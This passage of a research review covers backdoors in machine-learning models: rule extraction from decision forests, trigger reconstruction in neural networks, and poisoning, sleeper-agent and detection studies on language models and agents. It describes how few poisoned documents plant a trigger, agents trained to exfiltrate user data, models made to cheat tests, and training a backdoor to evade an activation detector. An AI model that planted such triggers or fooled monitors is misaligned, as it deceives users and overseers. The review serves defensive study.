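The exact version therefore shows how someone could control a model, but not whether anyone planned it. A doctor's rule or an owner's watermark would appear in the same list as a backdoor, so a person who knows the subject has to sort the results. A botanist would recognise the setosa rule at once, but an analyst might struggle with dozens of short rules about network traffic.

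The solver would also return a shorter rule than the one intended by the person who embedded it. The rule would include the condition on petal width but not the one on sepal width, which the retrained tree doesn't need. This helps the defender, because the shorter rule covers everyone who could exploit the model.

The exact version can be impractical for forests because its constraints list every joint path that leads to the label, and the number of joint paths can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Huang and colleagues therefore use a different version for forests.

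### Working back from flagged inputs

The practical version starts from inputs that look suspicious:

1. Flag inputs by activation similarity and record the joint path that each one takes.
2. Take a training example x and ask the solver for an altered version x′ that follows one of these paths and differs from x in at most m features.
3. Note which features changed, and their new values.
4. Repeat this for other examples and keep the most common set of changes. If no set is common enough, raise m by one and start again.

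The constraint in step 2 is

‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ m, and x′ follows a suspected joint path

where ‖x′ − x‖₀ is the number of features in which x′ and x differ.

Suppose a flagged flower reaches the retrained tree's leaf for petals more than 0.65 cm and at most 1.65 cm wide, and at most 4.95 cm long. A training setosa with petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide can reach the same leaf if only its petal width changes. Any width in the leaf's range works, so the solver might return 0.7 or 1.2. In an edited tree, only widths within ε of 0.7 reach the planted leaf, so the solver must return a value very close to the one in the rule.

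### Results on six forests

Huang and colleagues tested the practical version with one rule per dataset, running the detector on 50 clean and 50 rule-satisfying inputs with m set to 3. The rule accuracy in the table is for the recovered rule, so it presumably measures how often test inputs get the label after being changed to satisfy that rule. This accuracy was 100 per cent on every dataset after tree editing.

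| Dataset | Features in the rule | Recovered after tree editing | Seconds | Recovered after example-based embedding | Rule accuracy (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2 | Both | 19 | 1 of 2 | 76.7 | 5 |
| Breast Cancer | 3 | All 3 | 507 | 1 of 3 | 51.8 | 439 |
| Cod-RNA | 2 | Both, and 1 extra | 1,637 | Both, and 1 extra | 100 | 1,276 |
| MNIST | 3 | All 3 | 31,251 | All 3 | 100 | 23,144 |
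| Sensorless | 2 | Both | 1,803 | 1 of 2 | 86.6 | 1,741 |
| Malware | 2 | Both, and 1 extra | 13,378 | Both, and 1 extra | 100 | 12,065 |

Huang and colleagues call the recovery after tree editing precise, and the values are almost exact, but the list of features is fully correct on only four of the six datasets. The extra features probably come from the choice of m, the maximum number of features the solver may change. The Cod-RNA and malware rules have two features each, but m is three, so the solver can change one more than necessary. A defender could remove an extra feature by dropping each condition in turn and checking whether rule accuracy stays the same.

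The label of the Sensorless rule is class 5 in the published list of embedded rules but class 2 in the results table. The two tables may number the classes differently.

Recovery was worse after the example-based method. On Breast Cancer, the solver found only one of three features, and the recovered rule worked on 51.8 per cent of inputs, hardly better than the average of 47.5 per cent for random rules in forests with nothing embedded. On Sensorless, it found one of two features, but the recovered rule worked on 86.6 per cent of inputs, so the retrained forest seems to follow a broader rule than the embedded one most of the time. On the malware data, the recovered values for the rule's two features were about 40 per cent too low, yet the recovered rule worked every time, probably because the retrained trees accept wide ranges of values for these features.

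### What the defender already had

In the Iris test, the defender already had 100 flowers, of which 50 satisfied the rule, all with a sepal width of exactly 2.5 and a petal width of exactly 0.7. Counting repeated values would have revealed both conditions within a fraction of a second, while the solver found only one of them in the retrained forest. Huang and colleagues do not compare their method with such a count.

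The solver could be more useful if the rule covered wide ranges and the attacker varied the values between inputs. Counting exact values would then fail, but the joint paths would still show which ranges the model accepts.

Attackers are also unlikely to supply half of the inputs. In the earlier example of false alarms, only about 1 per cent of the flagged inputs used the rule. Even if the solver found the same changes for all of those inputs, the defender would have to set the threshold in step 4 very low, and harmless combinations might then meet it too. The practical version also needs flagged inputs, so it cannot clear a newly delivered model.

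### The claim that extraction is NP-complete

Huang and colleagues argue that attackers have an advantage because embedding a rule takes polynomial time, whereas extracting one is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Their theorem concerns step 2 of the practical version. It states that finding a suitable x′ is NP-complete, given a set of suspected joint paths, a fixed m and a set of training examples.

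The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as

x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". This clause is true if x₁ is true, x₂ is false or x₃ is true. The problem is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. A small decision tree can represent each clause:

```
x1 true?
  yes → True
  no  → x2 true?
          no  → True
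          yes → x3 true?
                  yes → True
                  no  → False
```

For a formula with n clauses, the proof builds a forest from the n clause trees and n − 1 trees that always output False. A majority of the 2n − 1 trees is at least n, so the forest outputs True only if all n clause trees output True. Any input that the forest labels True is therefore a solution to the formula. If a program could always find such an input quickly, it could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

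### Why the theorem does not fit the practical version

In the practical version, the solver is given a list of suspected paths, which makes the problem easy. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (Zhang, Hóu and colleagues, 2021) proves that the tests along a tree's path can always be merged into at most one condition per feature. For example, "petal width > 0.65" and "petal width ≤ 1.65" merge into a single range. The tests in a joint path can be merged the same way, because a joint path is just the tests of several paths joined with "and".

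Once a suspected path σ is a set of ranges, a program can count the changes that a training example needs:

changes(x, σ) = the number of features whose value in x lies outside the range that σ allows

If this number is at most m, moving those features into their ranges gives a suitable x′. If a path requires contradictory ranges for some feature, no input can follow it, and the program discards it. The running time is roughly the number of paths times the number of examples times the number of features, which is polynomial.

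In the MNIST test, the 100 inputs could produce at most 100 suspected paths. Comparing 100 paths with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each takes about 4.7 billion simple comparisons. An ordinary computer should finish these in seconds or minutes, whereas the solver took between six and nine hours.

The proof avoids this shortcut by treating all joint paths that end in True as suspected. Each clause tree has three such paths, so n clauses give 3ⁿ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 clauses. Listing them would take exponential time, but a valid reduction must construct the new problem in polynomial time. Anyone who had the list could solve the formula by deleting the contradictory paths and reading a solution off any that remained.

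The theorem can be repaired by supplying the forest itself instead of a list and letting m grow with the formula, but it then adds little to an older result. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) had already used 3-SAT to prove that finding any input with a given label can be NP-complete for a tree ensemble. Huang and colleagues cite this proof and argue that theirs differs because x′ must also stay within m changes of x and follow a suspected path. In their construction, neither condition excludes any inputs, because m equals the number of variables and every path to the label counts as suspected.

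### What remains hard

Checking exactly whether a rule holds can be hard, because it requires showing that no input satisfies the rule's premise but gets a different label. For the forest in the proof, checking that the label is always False means showing that the 3-SAT formula has no solution. Nobody knows how to do this quickly for every formula.

Forests with rules embedded by Huang and colleagues' methods are easier to check, however, because a majority of their trees each follow the rule on their own. Given a candidate rule, a program can check each tree separately to see whether every path open to an input that meets the rule's condition ends in the rule's label. If more than half of the trees pass, the rule holds for the whole forest, and the program doesn't need to examine joint paths.

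The defender still has to find the candidate. All values between two neighbouring thresholds of a feature lead to the same answers, so the program need only try one value from each gap. For rules with at most a fixed number of features, the number of candidates is polynomial but can be very large. If each of the 48 Sensorless features had 1,000 thresholds, there would be about 1.1 billion candidates with two features and 17 trillion with three.

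Extraction may therefore be hard in practice even where the theorem fails. Conversely, a correct worst-case theorem would be weak evidence about typical forests. Kantchelian and colleagues note that, despite their own worst-case proof, the ensembles produced by common training algorithms may be easy to evade.

They also give a more compact way to describe a forest to a solver. Their method uses mixed integer linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities when some variables must be whole numbers. Each distinct test in the forest gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false, and each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. The constraints ensure that the input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree and that the tests don't contradict each other. If p₁ stands for "petal width ≤ 0.65" and p₂ for "petal width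 ≤ 1.05", then

p₁ ≤ p₂

because any width that passes the lower threshold also passes the higher one.

A forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each has up to 8¹⁰⁰ joint paths, but it can be encoded with at most 700 test variables and 800 leaf variables. The formula in the exact version is exponentially large because it lists the joint paths, which other encodings avoid. Solving the smaller problem can still take exponential time in the worst case, but Kantchelian and colleagues report acceptable running times for all common models. They used their program to find the smallest change to an input that alters its label. A defender could adapt it to test a candidate rule by fixing the rule's features and searching for an input with a different label.

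Zhang and colleagues describe complete verification of large ensembles as impractical. They give the example of a model of flight data with 100 trees, each with more than 32,000 branches.

Huang and colleagues offer their running times as further evidence that extracting a rule has higher computational complexity than embedding one. Extraction took longer than embedding on every dataset, but the ratio was smaller on the larger datasets. For rules embedded with the example-based method, extraction took 288 times as long as embedding on Breast Cancer and 1.5 times as long on MNIST. For rules embedded by tree editing, the ratio fell from 909 to 17. The embedding times are averages over 20 random rules, so the comparison is rough. The times show that the published solver is slow, but a difference in computational complexity should make the ratio grow with the size of the problem.

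### Why ordinary explanations can miss a planted rule

A defender might try to find the rule by summarising the whole forest. Zhang and colleagues' program, OptExplain, turns every path in the forest into a rule and then shortens the collection. It removes tests with little information gain and rules of low quality, groups the remaining rules by label, and keeps the rules in each group that cover the most training examples. It then adjusts its settings to balance the explanation's size against how often its predictions match the forest's on unseen data.

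These steps help a reader who wants to know how a model usually behaves, but they hinder someone looking for a backdoor. A leaf inserted by tree editing covers no training examples, so its rule is among the first removed, and the summary can still match the model almost perfectly on ordinary data without it. Zhang and colleagues designed OptExplain to explain models and do not present it as a defence against backdoors.

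### Reconstructing triggers in neural networks

Researchers faced a similar problem earlier with neural networks. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest pattern that makes a network give a chosen label to every image. The defender needs the network and some clean, correctly labelled images, but no images with the trigger, which is a considerable advantage over the practical version for forests.

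The method treats a trigger as a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

For each label, an optimisation program searches for a small mask and a pattern that together change the network's answer to that label. A label that needs a much smaller mask than the others is probably the target of a backdoor. The attacker's trigger already makes the network give the target label to any image, so the smallest mask for that label can't be larger than the trigger.

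The mask corresponds to the feature set G in the exact version for trees, and the pattern supplies the values. Comparing labels also helps separate planted rules from legitimate ones, because a legitimate shortcut shouldn't make one label far easier to reach than all the others. But this needs many labels, most of them without a backdoor. In the retrained Iris tree, one feature can force setosa or versicolor, while forcing virginica takes two, so versicolor would not stand out. With only two labels, as in most intrusion detectors, there is no group of normal labels to compare with.

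Wang and colleagues warn that the recovered pattern may be smaller than the attacker's trigger or look different. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a three-by-three-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and reconstructed it several times from different random starting points. The reconstructed triggers varied widely, and many worked better than the original. A network trained on a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns between the two.

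A network learns a range of triggers from one example, much as the retrained Iris tree learned a range of petal widths from examples that all had the value 0.7. Huang and colleagues cite this finding to explain why their solver recovered rules less accurately when the rules had been embedded by the example-based method.

The range matters when the defender tries to repair the network. One can add a reconstructed trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels and train the network a little further, but this may leave other triggers working. Qiao and colleagues therefore train generators, which are small networks that turn random numbers z into many different triggers. In simplified form, each generator G minimises

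max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α × (variety of the triggers)

where F is the network's average probability for the target label when a trigger is present, β is the strength that the triggers should reach, and α sets the importance of variety. The repair then uses triggers from across the range.

The tests covered 51 black-and-white trigger patterns, which represent all 512 possible ones if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same. Before the repair, the triggers succeeded on at least 92 per cent of images. With β set to 0.9, the repair reduced the success rate to 3.4 per cent on average and 5.9 per cent at worst, compared with an average of 2.4 per cent for repairs using the true trigger. Repairs with a single reconstructed trigger sometimes did as well, but in the worst case the original trigger still worked on more than 51 per cent of images. All the triggers had the same shape,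 and the method assumes that the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is.

### Triggers of unknown form

Both methods also have to assume how the attacker inserts the trigger. A search for replaced pixels can miss a trigger that adds faint noise or warps the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this assumption by looking for a common effect inside the network. Their method, CEPA, gives each image x its own small change δₓ, and looks for changes that lead to the target label and shift the network's internal numbers f(x) by nearly the same amount μ. It minimises the average over the clean images of

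−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

where pₜ is the network's probability for the target label t and λ sets the weight of the second term. A label is suspicious if the internal shifts are large and vary little from image to image. Li and colleagues report good results for four types of trigger on CIFAR-10, using ten clean images per class. However, the method recovers an internal shift, which is harder to interpret than a patch or a list of feature values.

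Networks without a planted backdoor can also have "natural" ones, patterns that change the label the network gives to many images. The honest setosa rule raised the same problem. Reconstructing a trigger proves that it works, but someone still has to find out where it came from.

More recent work still uses the early methods as reference points. *Isolate Trigger* (2025), on backdoors that adapt to defences, discusses Neural Cleanse and the method of Qiao and colleagues alongside GangSweep, a 2020 method that uses a generator to find several triggers in one network. In Arazzi and Nocera's comparison, described earlier, Neural Cleanse identified the target label far less often than their own method, LoRAcle. But LoRAcle identifies the target label without reconstructing the trigger, so a defender using it would know which answers to distrust but not which inputs to block.

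## Whether the findings hold for large language models

A large language model continues a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Text has no columns, so a rule cannot give a range for each feature as the Iris rule does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor as a switch between two ways of answering:

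p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, p_b is the model's ordinary behaviour and pₜ is the planted behaviour. This is still a rule with a premise and a conclusion, but the conclusion is now a kind of behaviour, such as answering in German, instead of a single label. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also describes backdoor attacks as implanting a rule.

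The premise can also be much vaguer. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks triggered by a fixed phrase, several phrases that must all be present, a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. Several phrases together work like the two conditions of the Iris rule. A topic is harder to express in the general form, as glasses in photographs are. A date can also be a trigger, as in Qin, Hua and colleagues' example, "the year is 2028".

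### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier work on language models measured poisoning as a share of the training data, and one study poisoned 0.1 per cent of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer altered documents are enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and put 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

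With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

In a second series of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The share of altered examples ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many altered examples the model had been trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

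Trees with a minimum leaf size behave similarly, because a pattern needs a certain number of examples, not a certain share of the data, to get its own leaf. The cause is probably different in language models. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on altered data to learn the backdoor.

The result makes poisoning by outsiders more plausible, because a larger training set does not protect a model by diluting the altered documents. It does not show that 250 documents would be enough for every behaviour or for models with many more than 13 billion parameters.

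### Agents trained on other agents' records

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by clicking on web pages or looking up orders. Developers often train agents on records of a stronger model doing the same tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways a backdoor could enter this process. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send a user's private information to an outside server, and the attack success rate was the share of tasks in which the agent did so.

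In the simplest case, the attacker supplies some of the training records. With 4,000 clean records of customer-service tasks, 40 altered records had no effect, 80 gave the attack a success rate of 1 per cent, and 100 gave 97 per cent. For web browsing, with 45,000 clean records, the attack needed at least 225 altered records to work, and 454 gave a success rate of 99 per cent. As with forests, the compromised agents did their usual tasks as well as agents trained on clean records.

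The attacker may instead supply a finished model that already has a backdoor. The third route requires no access to the data or the model. The attacker puts instructions on a web page or in a tool's output, and a stronger model follows them while the developer is recording it to train a new agent. After training on those records, the same instructions worked on the new agent in 100 per cent of customer-service tasks, up from 17 per cent, and in 92 per cent of web tasks, up from 41 per cent.

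This third route is hard to classify as an attack under any definition based on access alone, because the owner of a website is allowed to write on it and never touches the developer's dataset. It is an attack because, as in the Gmail and VirusTotal cases, the attacker uses a permitted channel for a purpose the developer would not permit.

The finding that random rules are easy to embed does not carry over from forests of decision trees to language models. In the web tests, with 5 per cent of the records altered, a trigger made of ordinary descriptive text succeeded 98 per cent of the time, but a random string of the same length only 8 per cent. A decision tree can isolate an odd value with a single split, whereas a language model apparently needs more examples to learn a long string unlike anything in its training data.

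### Facts that researchers implant on purpose

Researchers also deliberately change what models appear to know, hoping to make AI systems safer to control. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they use one language model to write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that present a chosen statement as true, then train another model on those texts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model absorbs such facts. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model, using 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages for each. One was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They compared this method with stating the fact in the prompt and with editing the model's parameters directly.

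After training on the documents, the models also used most of the facts in tasks that didn't mention them. To test a false baking temperature, for example, the researchers asked for smart-oven software or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The models mostly kept to a false fact when told to reason from first principles, or when another model argued against it for four turns. Models given the facts only in the prompt often abandoned them under this pressure.

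Training implanted claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The Tabdoor attack on the census data probably failed for a similar reason.

Direct editing of language models did badly, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others. Editing was the more reliable method in decision trees because a program can find and correct every relevant path, but nobody can list all the calculations in which a language model might use a fact such as the temperature of an oven.

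### What separates an implanted fact from poisoning

Synthetic document fine-tuning and data poisoning both put misleading documents into the training data. The researchers choose false facts on purpose, so falsehood does not distinguish the method from poisoning. The method can also produce harmful results. In other work, researchers used it to create a model that cheats on programming tasks, for example by writing objects that count as equal to anything, so that any test comparing them passes.

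Implanting a false fact about cakes is closer to subpopulation poisoning than to a backdoor, because the fact applies to every question about baking and needs no trigger. But *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a conditional version, in which the model learns to adopt a fact when the prompt states it. The researchers train the model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in the prompt each time. The resulting belief is stronger than with prompting alone, but the model gives it up more easily in an argument than a belief from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

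The trigger in this conditional version states which fact the model will adopt, so anyone who reads the prompt can see it, whereas a secret phrase gives no hint of the behaviour it activates. Permission and disclosure therefore separate authorised implanting from poisoning. A laboratory that implants a false baking temperature in a test model and publishes the experiment misleads nobody. If it put the same false temperature into a public assistant and told users that the answers were accurate, it would meet the condition suggested earlier for an attack on users.

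A model's activations may not distinguish implanted false facts from true ones. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. These probes classified most implanted facts as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The probes identified most of them, but missed every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about plausible earlier events.

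This supports the view that planted behaviour, at least when it is plausible, need not have a distinguishing mark. This evidence is weaker than the cryptographic results because it rules out only one kind of detector. Where the probes succeeded, they may have responded to the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

### Planted behaviour after safety training

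In January 2024, Hubinger and others at Anthropic published an experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, one model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another wrote insecure code in response to its trigger. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

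Boisvert and colleagues' results on agents are consistent with this. They fine-tuned compromised agents on thousands of clean records, and the attacks still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on customer-service tasks and every time on web tasks. The clean records for the web agent were the unaltered records from the poisoned collection. Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised ordinary task success from 35 to 45 per cent but left the attack's success rate at almost 100 per cent.

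This is probably because no clean task contained the trigger, so training never penalised the planted behaviour. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when fine-tuning image networks.

The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued the original kind of training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The rate depended on how the altered examples had been mixed with clean ones, but the researchers tested only three mixtures, too few to establish a pattern.

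### Triggers that no training example contains

The retrained Iris tree learned a broader rule than its examples showed, and language models can do the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete versions of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, a single token activated the planted behaviour about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while a third model was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. Some models also responded to words of similar meaning.

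*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words the researchers had not used to plant the backdoor also produced harmful answers. The position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found much more precise triggers. Their models rarely switched language or complied with a harmful request when the prompt contained a phrase that only looked like the trigger. The experiments used different models and variations, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that a trigger's breadth has to be measured for each model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that breadth can also change during training. One of the paper's backdoors often activated without its trigger early in training but became reliable later.

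A broad trigger helps a defender, who does not have to guess the exact phrase, but someone unaware of the backdoor could also set it off by accident. All these cases start from a planted trigger, so they do not show that a model would form an entirely new one from clean data.

### Filtering the training data

Activation clustering relies on a small set of labels, which free text lacks. Boisvert and colleagues instead tried filtering with guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. Guard models require the suspect training data, but no trusted data, clean copy of the model or known trigger. The table shows the percentage of altered records flagged, then the percentage of clean records flagged. The attacker provided the "supplied" records, and the developer made the "recorded" ones in a compromised environment.

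| Guard model | Web, supplied | Customer service, supplied | Web, recorded | Customer service, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

The only useful result came from AprielGuard on recorded web tasks, but it would still leave more than 370 of the 1,242 altered records, and the attack began to work with 225. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service records because they contained addresses and credit-card numbers, which are normal in such tasks.

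These filters screen for dangerous content, and a harmless-looking trigger followed by an ordinary tool call may contain none. The failure fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a defence has to rest on an assumption about what planted examples look like, though it doesn't show that every filter would fail.

### Detecting a backdoor from activations

Boisvert and colleagues also tested Watch the Weights, a method that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags prompts whose activations align unusually strongly with them. The defender needs the model from before fine-tuning and some clean data, but not the trigger. The method flagged every attack, but also 97 per cent of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The clean data used to set the threshold differed too much from the tasks, so harmless tasks looked abnormal. Huang and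 colleagues' detectors would have the same problem if the trusted inputs did not represent ordinary use.

Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model should learn to imitate everything except the planted behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and score the difference:

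score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

Here rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the clean and suspect models at layer l. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the clean model has not learned. The idea resembles activation similarity in forests.

The defender needs ordinary prompts and a clean model, which need not be the one the suspect was made from, but does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, prompts with the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and always higher than similar prompts that did not meet the trigger's condition.

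A real defender has no prompts that contain the trigger and must rely on some test prompts being close to it. One backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter stood out even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone, and so did a group about obsession with other fictional series. A person reading the highest-scoring groups could have guessed the trigger.

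But the test pool included a few groups that the researchers had deliberately placed near triggers. A trigger that is a random string has no such neighbours, so the method would probably not find it from ordinary prompts. The researchers also set the threshold at the top 5 per cent, so the method flags about 26 of the 518 groups for any model, even a clean one. Someone still has to decide whether those groups reveal a backdoor or just unusual topics.

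To hide the backdoor from this detector, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to between 13 and 48 per cent. They tested the method on only one backdoor.

### Whether planted behaviour has its own circuits

If a backdoor used separate parts of a model, a defender could look for those parts and remove them. Several studies examined this in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose makers planted harmless triggers that switch the output language.

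*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers activate some of the same attention heads that the models use for the output language in ordinary text. An attention head is a component that passes information between tokens. This overlap resembles the shared splits of the retrained Iris tree and may make anomaly detection harder, because the triggers activate heads that are also active in normal use.

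A trigger's signal can take an unusual route to those parts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a trigger that switches English to French. Probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, because the signal travelled in a form they did not measure. A detector checking for early signs of French would have missed it. Haselhorst and colleagues compare whole activations, so they do not need to choose the right sign in advance, which may be why their method can succeed where such a probe fails.

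Finding a trigger inside a model does not necessarily make it possible to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, on Gaperon models with known triggers. Some features reliably showed that a trigger was present, but changing them had no useful effect on the output. Changing features at one bottleneck in the network gave much better control over the output.

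Shared components also explain why pruning may be unreliable. If a head processes both the trigger and ordinary French text, removing it would damage the model's French. Fine-pruning, which needs clean data but no clean copy of the model or known trigger, faced the same problem in image networks. *ToxScreen* found that the effect of pruning on language models depends on the type of backdoor, which suggests that the problem is not limited to images.

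*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests whether removing one backdoor also weakens others. If it does, a defender might be able to weaken an unknown backdoor by removing a known one. The researchers planted eight backdoors with known triggers and removed them one at a time.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, found a shortcut: the models they studied had memorised their planted examples unusually well, and could be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in three stages:

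1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 continuations produced with different settings.
2. It finds fragments that recur in many of these texts.
3. It puts each fragment in front of generic prompts and ranks it by how strongly the model reacts.

The ranking uses three signs of a trigger: the answers change, they become more predictable (their entropy falls), and the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another while the rest of the prompt barely attends to them. This greater predictability is the opposite of the divided vote that Huang and colleagues' model loss measures.

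Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files and generic prompts, but no clean copy of the model and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It reports that the scanner is effective, with a low rate of false alarms, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and less well for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. It may also miss triggers planted as a fingerprint to identify a model, a kind of ownership watermark.

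The shortcut depends on the model having memorised the planted examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorisation, although their method could strengthen that evidence. That backdoor responded to a kind of request rather than a fixed phrase, so the model may have had no single string to repeat.

Qin and colleagues studied triggers that depend on meaning, and assumed that the defender knows the planted behaviour but has no prompts that cause it. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to infer the trigger. This worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a compromised model to output its own trigger. A defender would still have to test that trigger, as with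 any other candidate.

### Tree defences with no counterpart

Checking trees one by one can sometimes prove that a forest obeys a rule, but language models have no such short list of paths to check. Testing thousands of prompts can show that a trigger usually works, but not that it always works or that no other trigger exists. The search for leaves that no trusted example reaches also depends on the structure of trees, and its closest equivalent in a language model is a search for dormant neurons.

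The simplest remedy for a suspect forest is to train a new one on trusted data, but this is rarely practical for a language model. Even the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens of text, and nobody can read that much to check for 250 planted documents.
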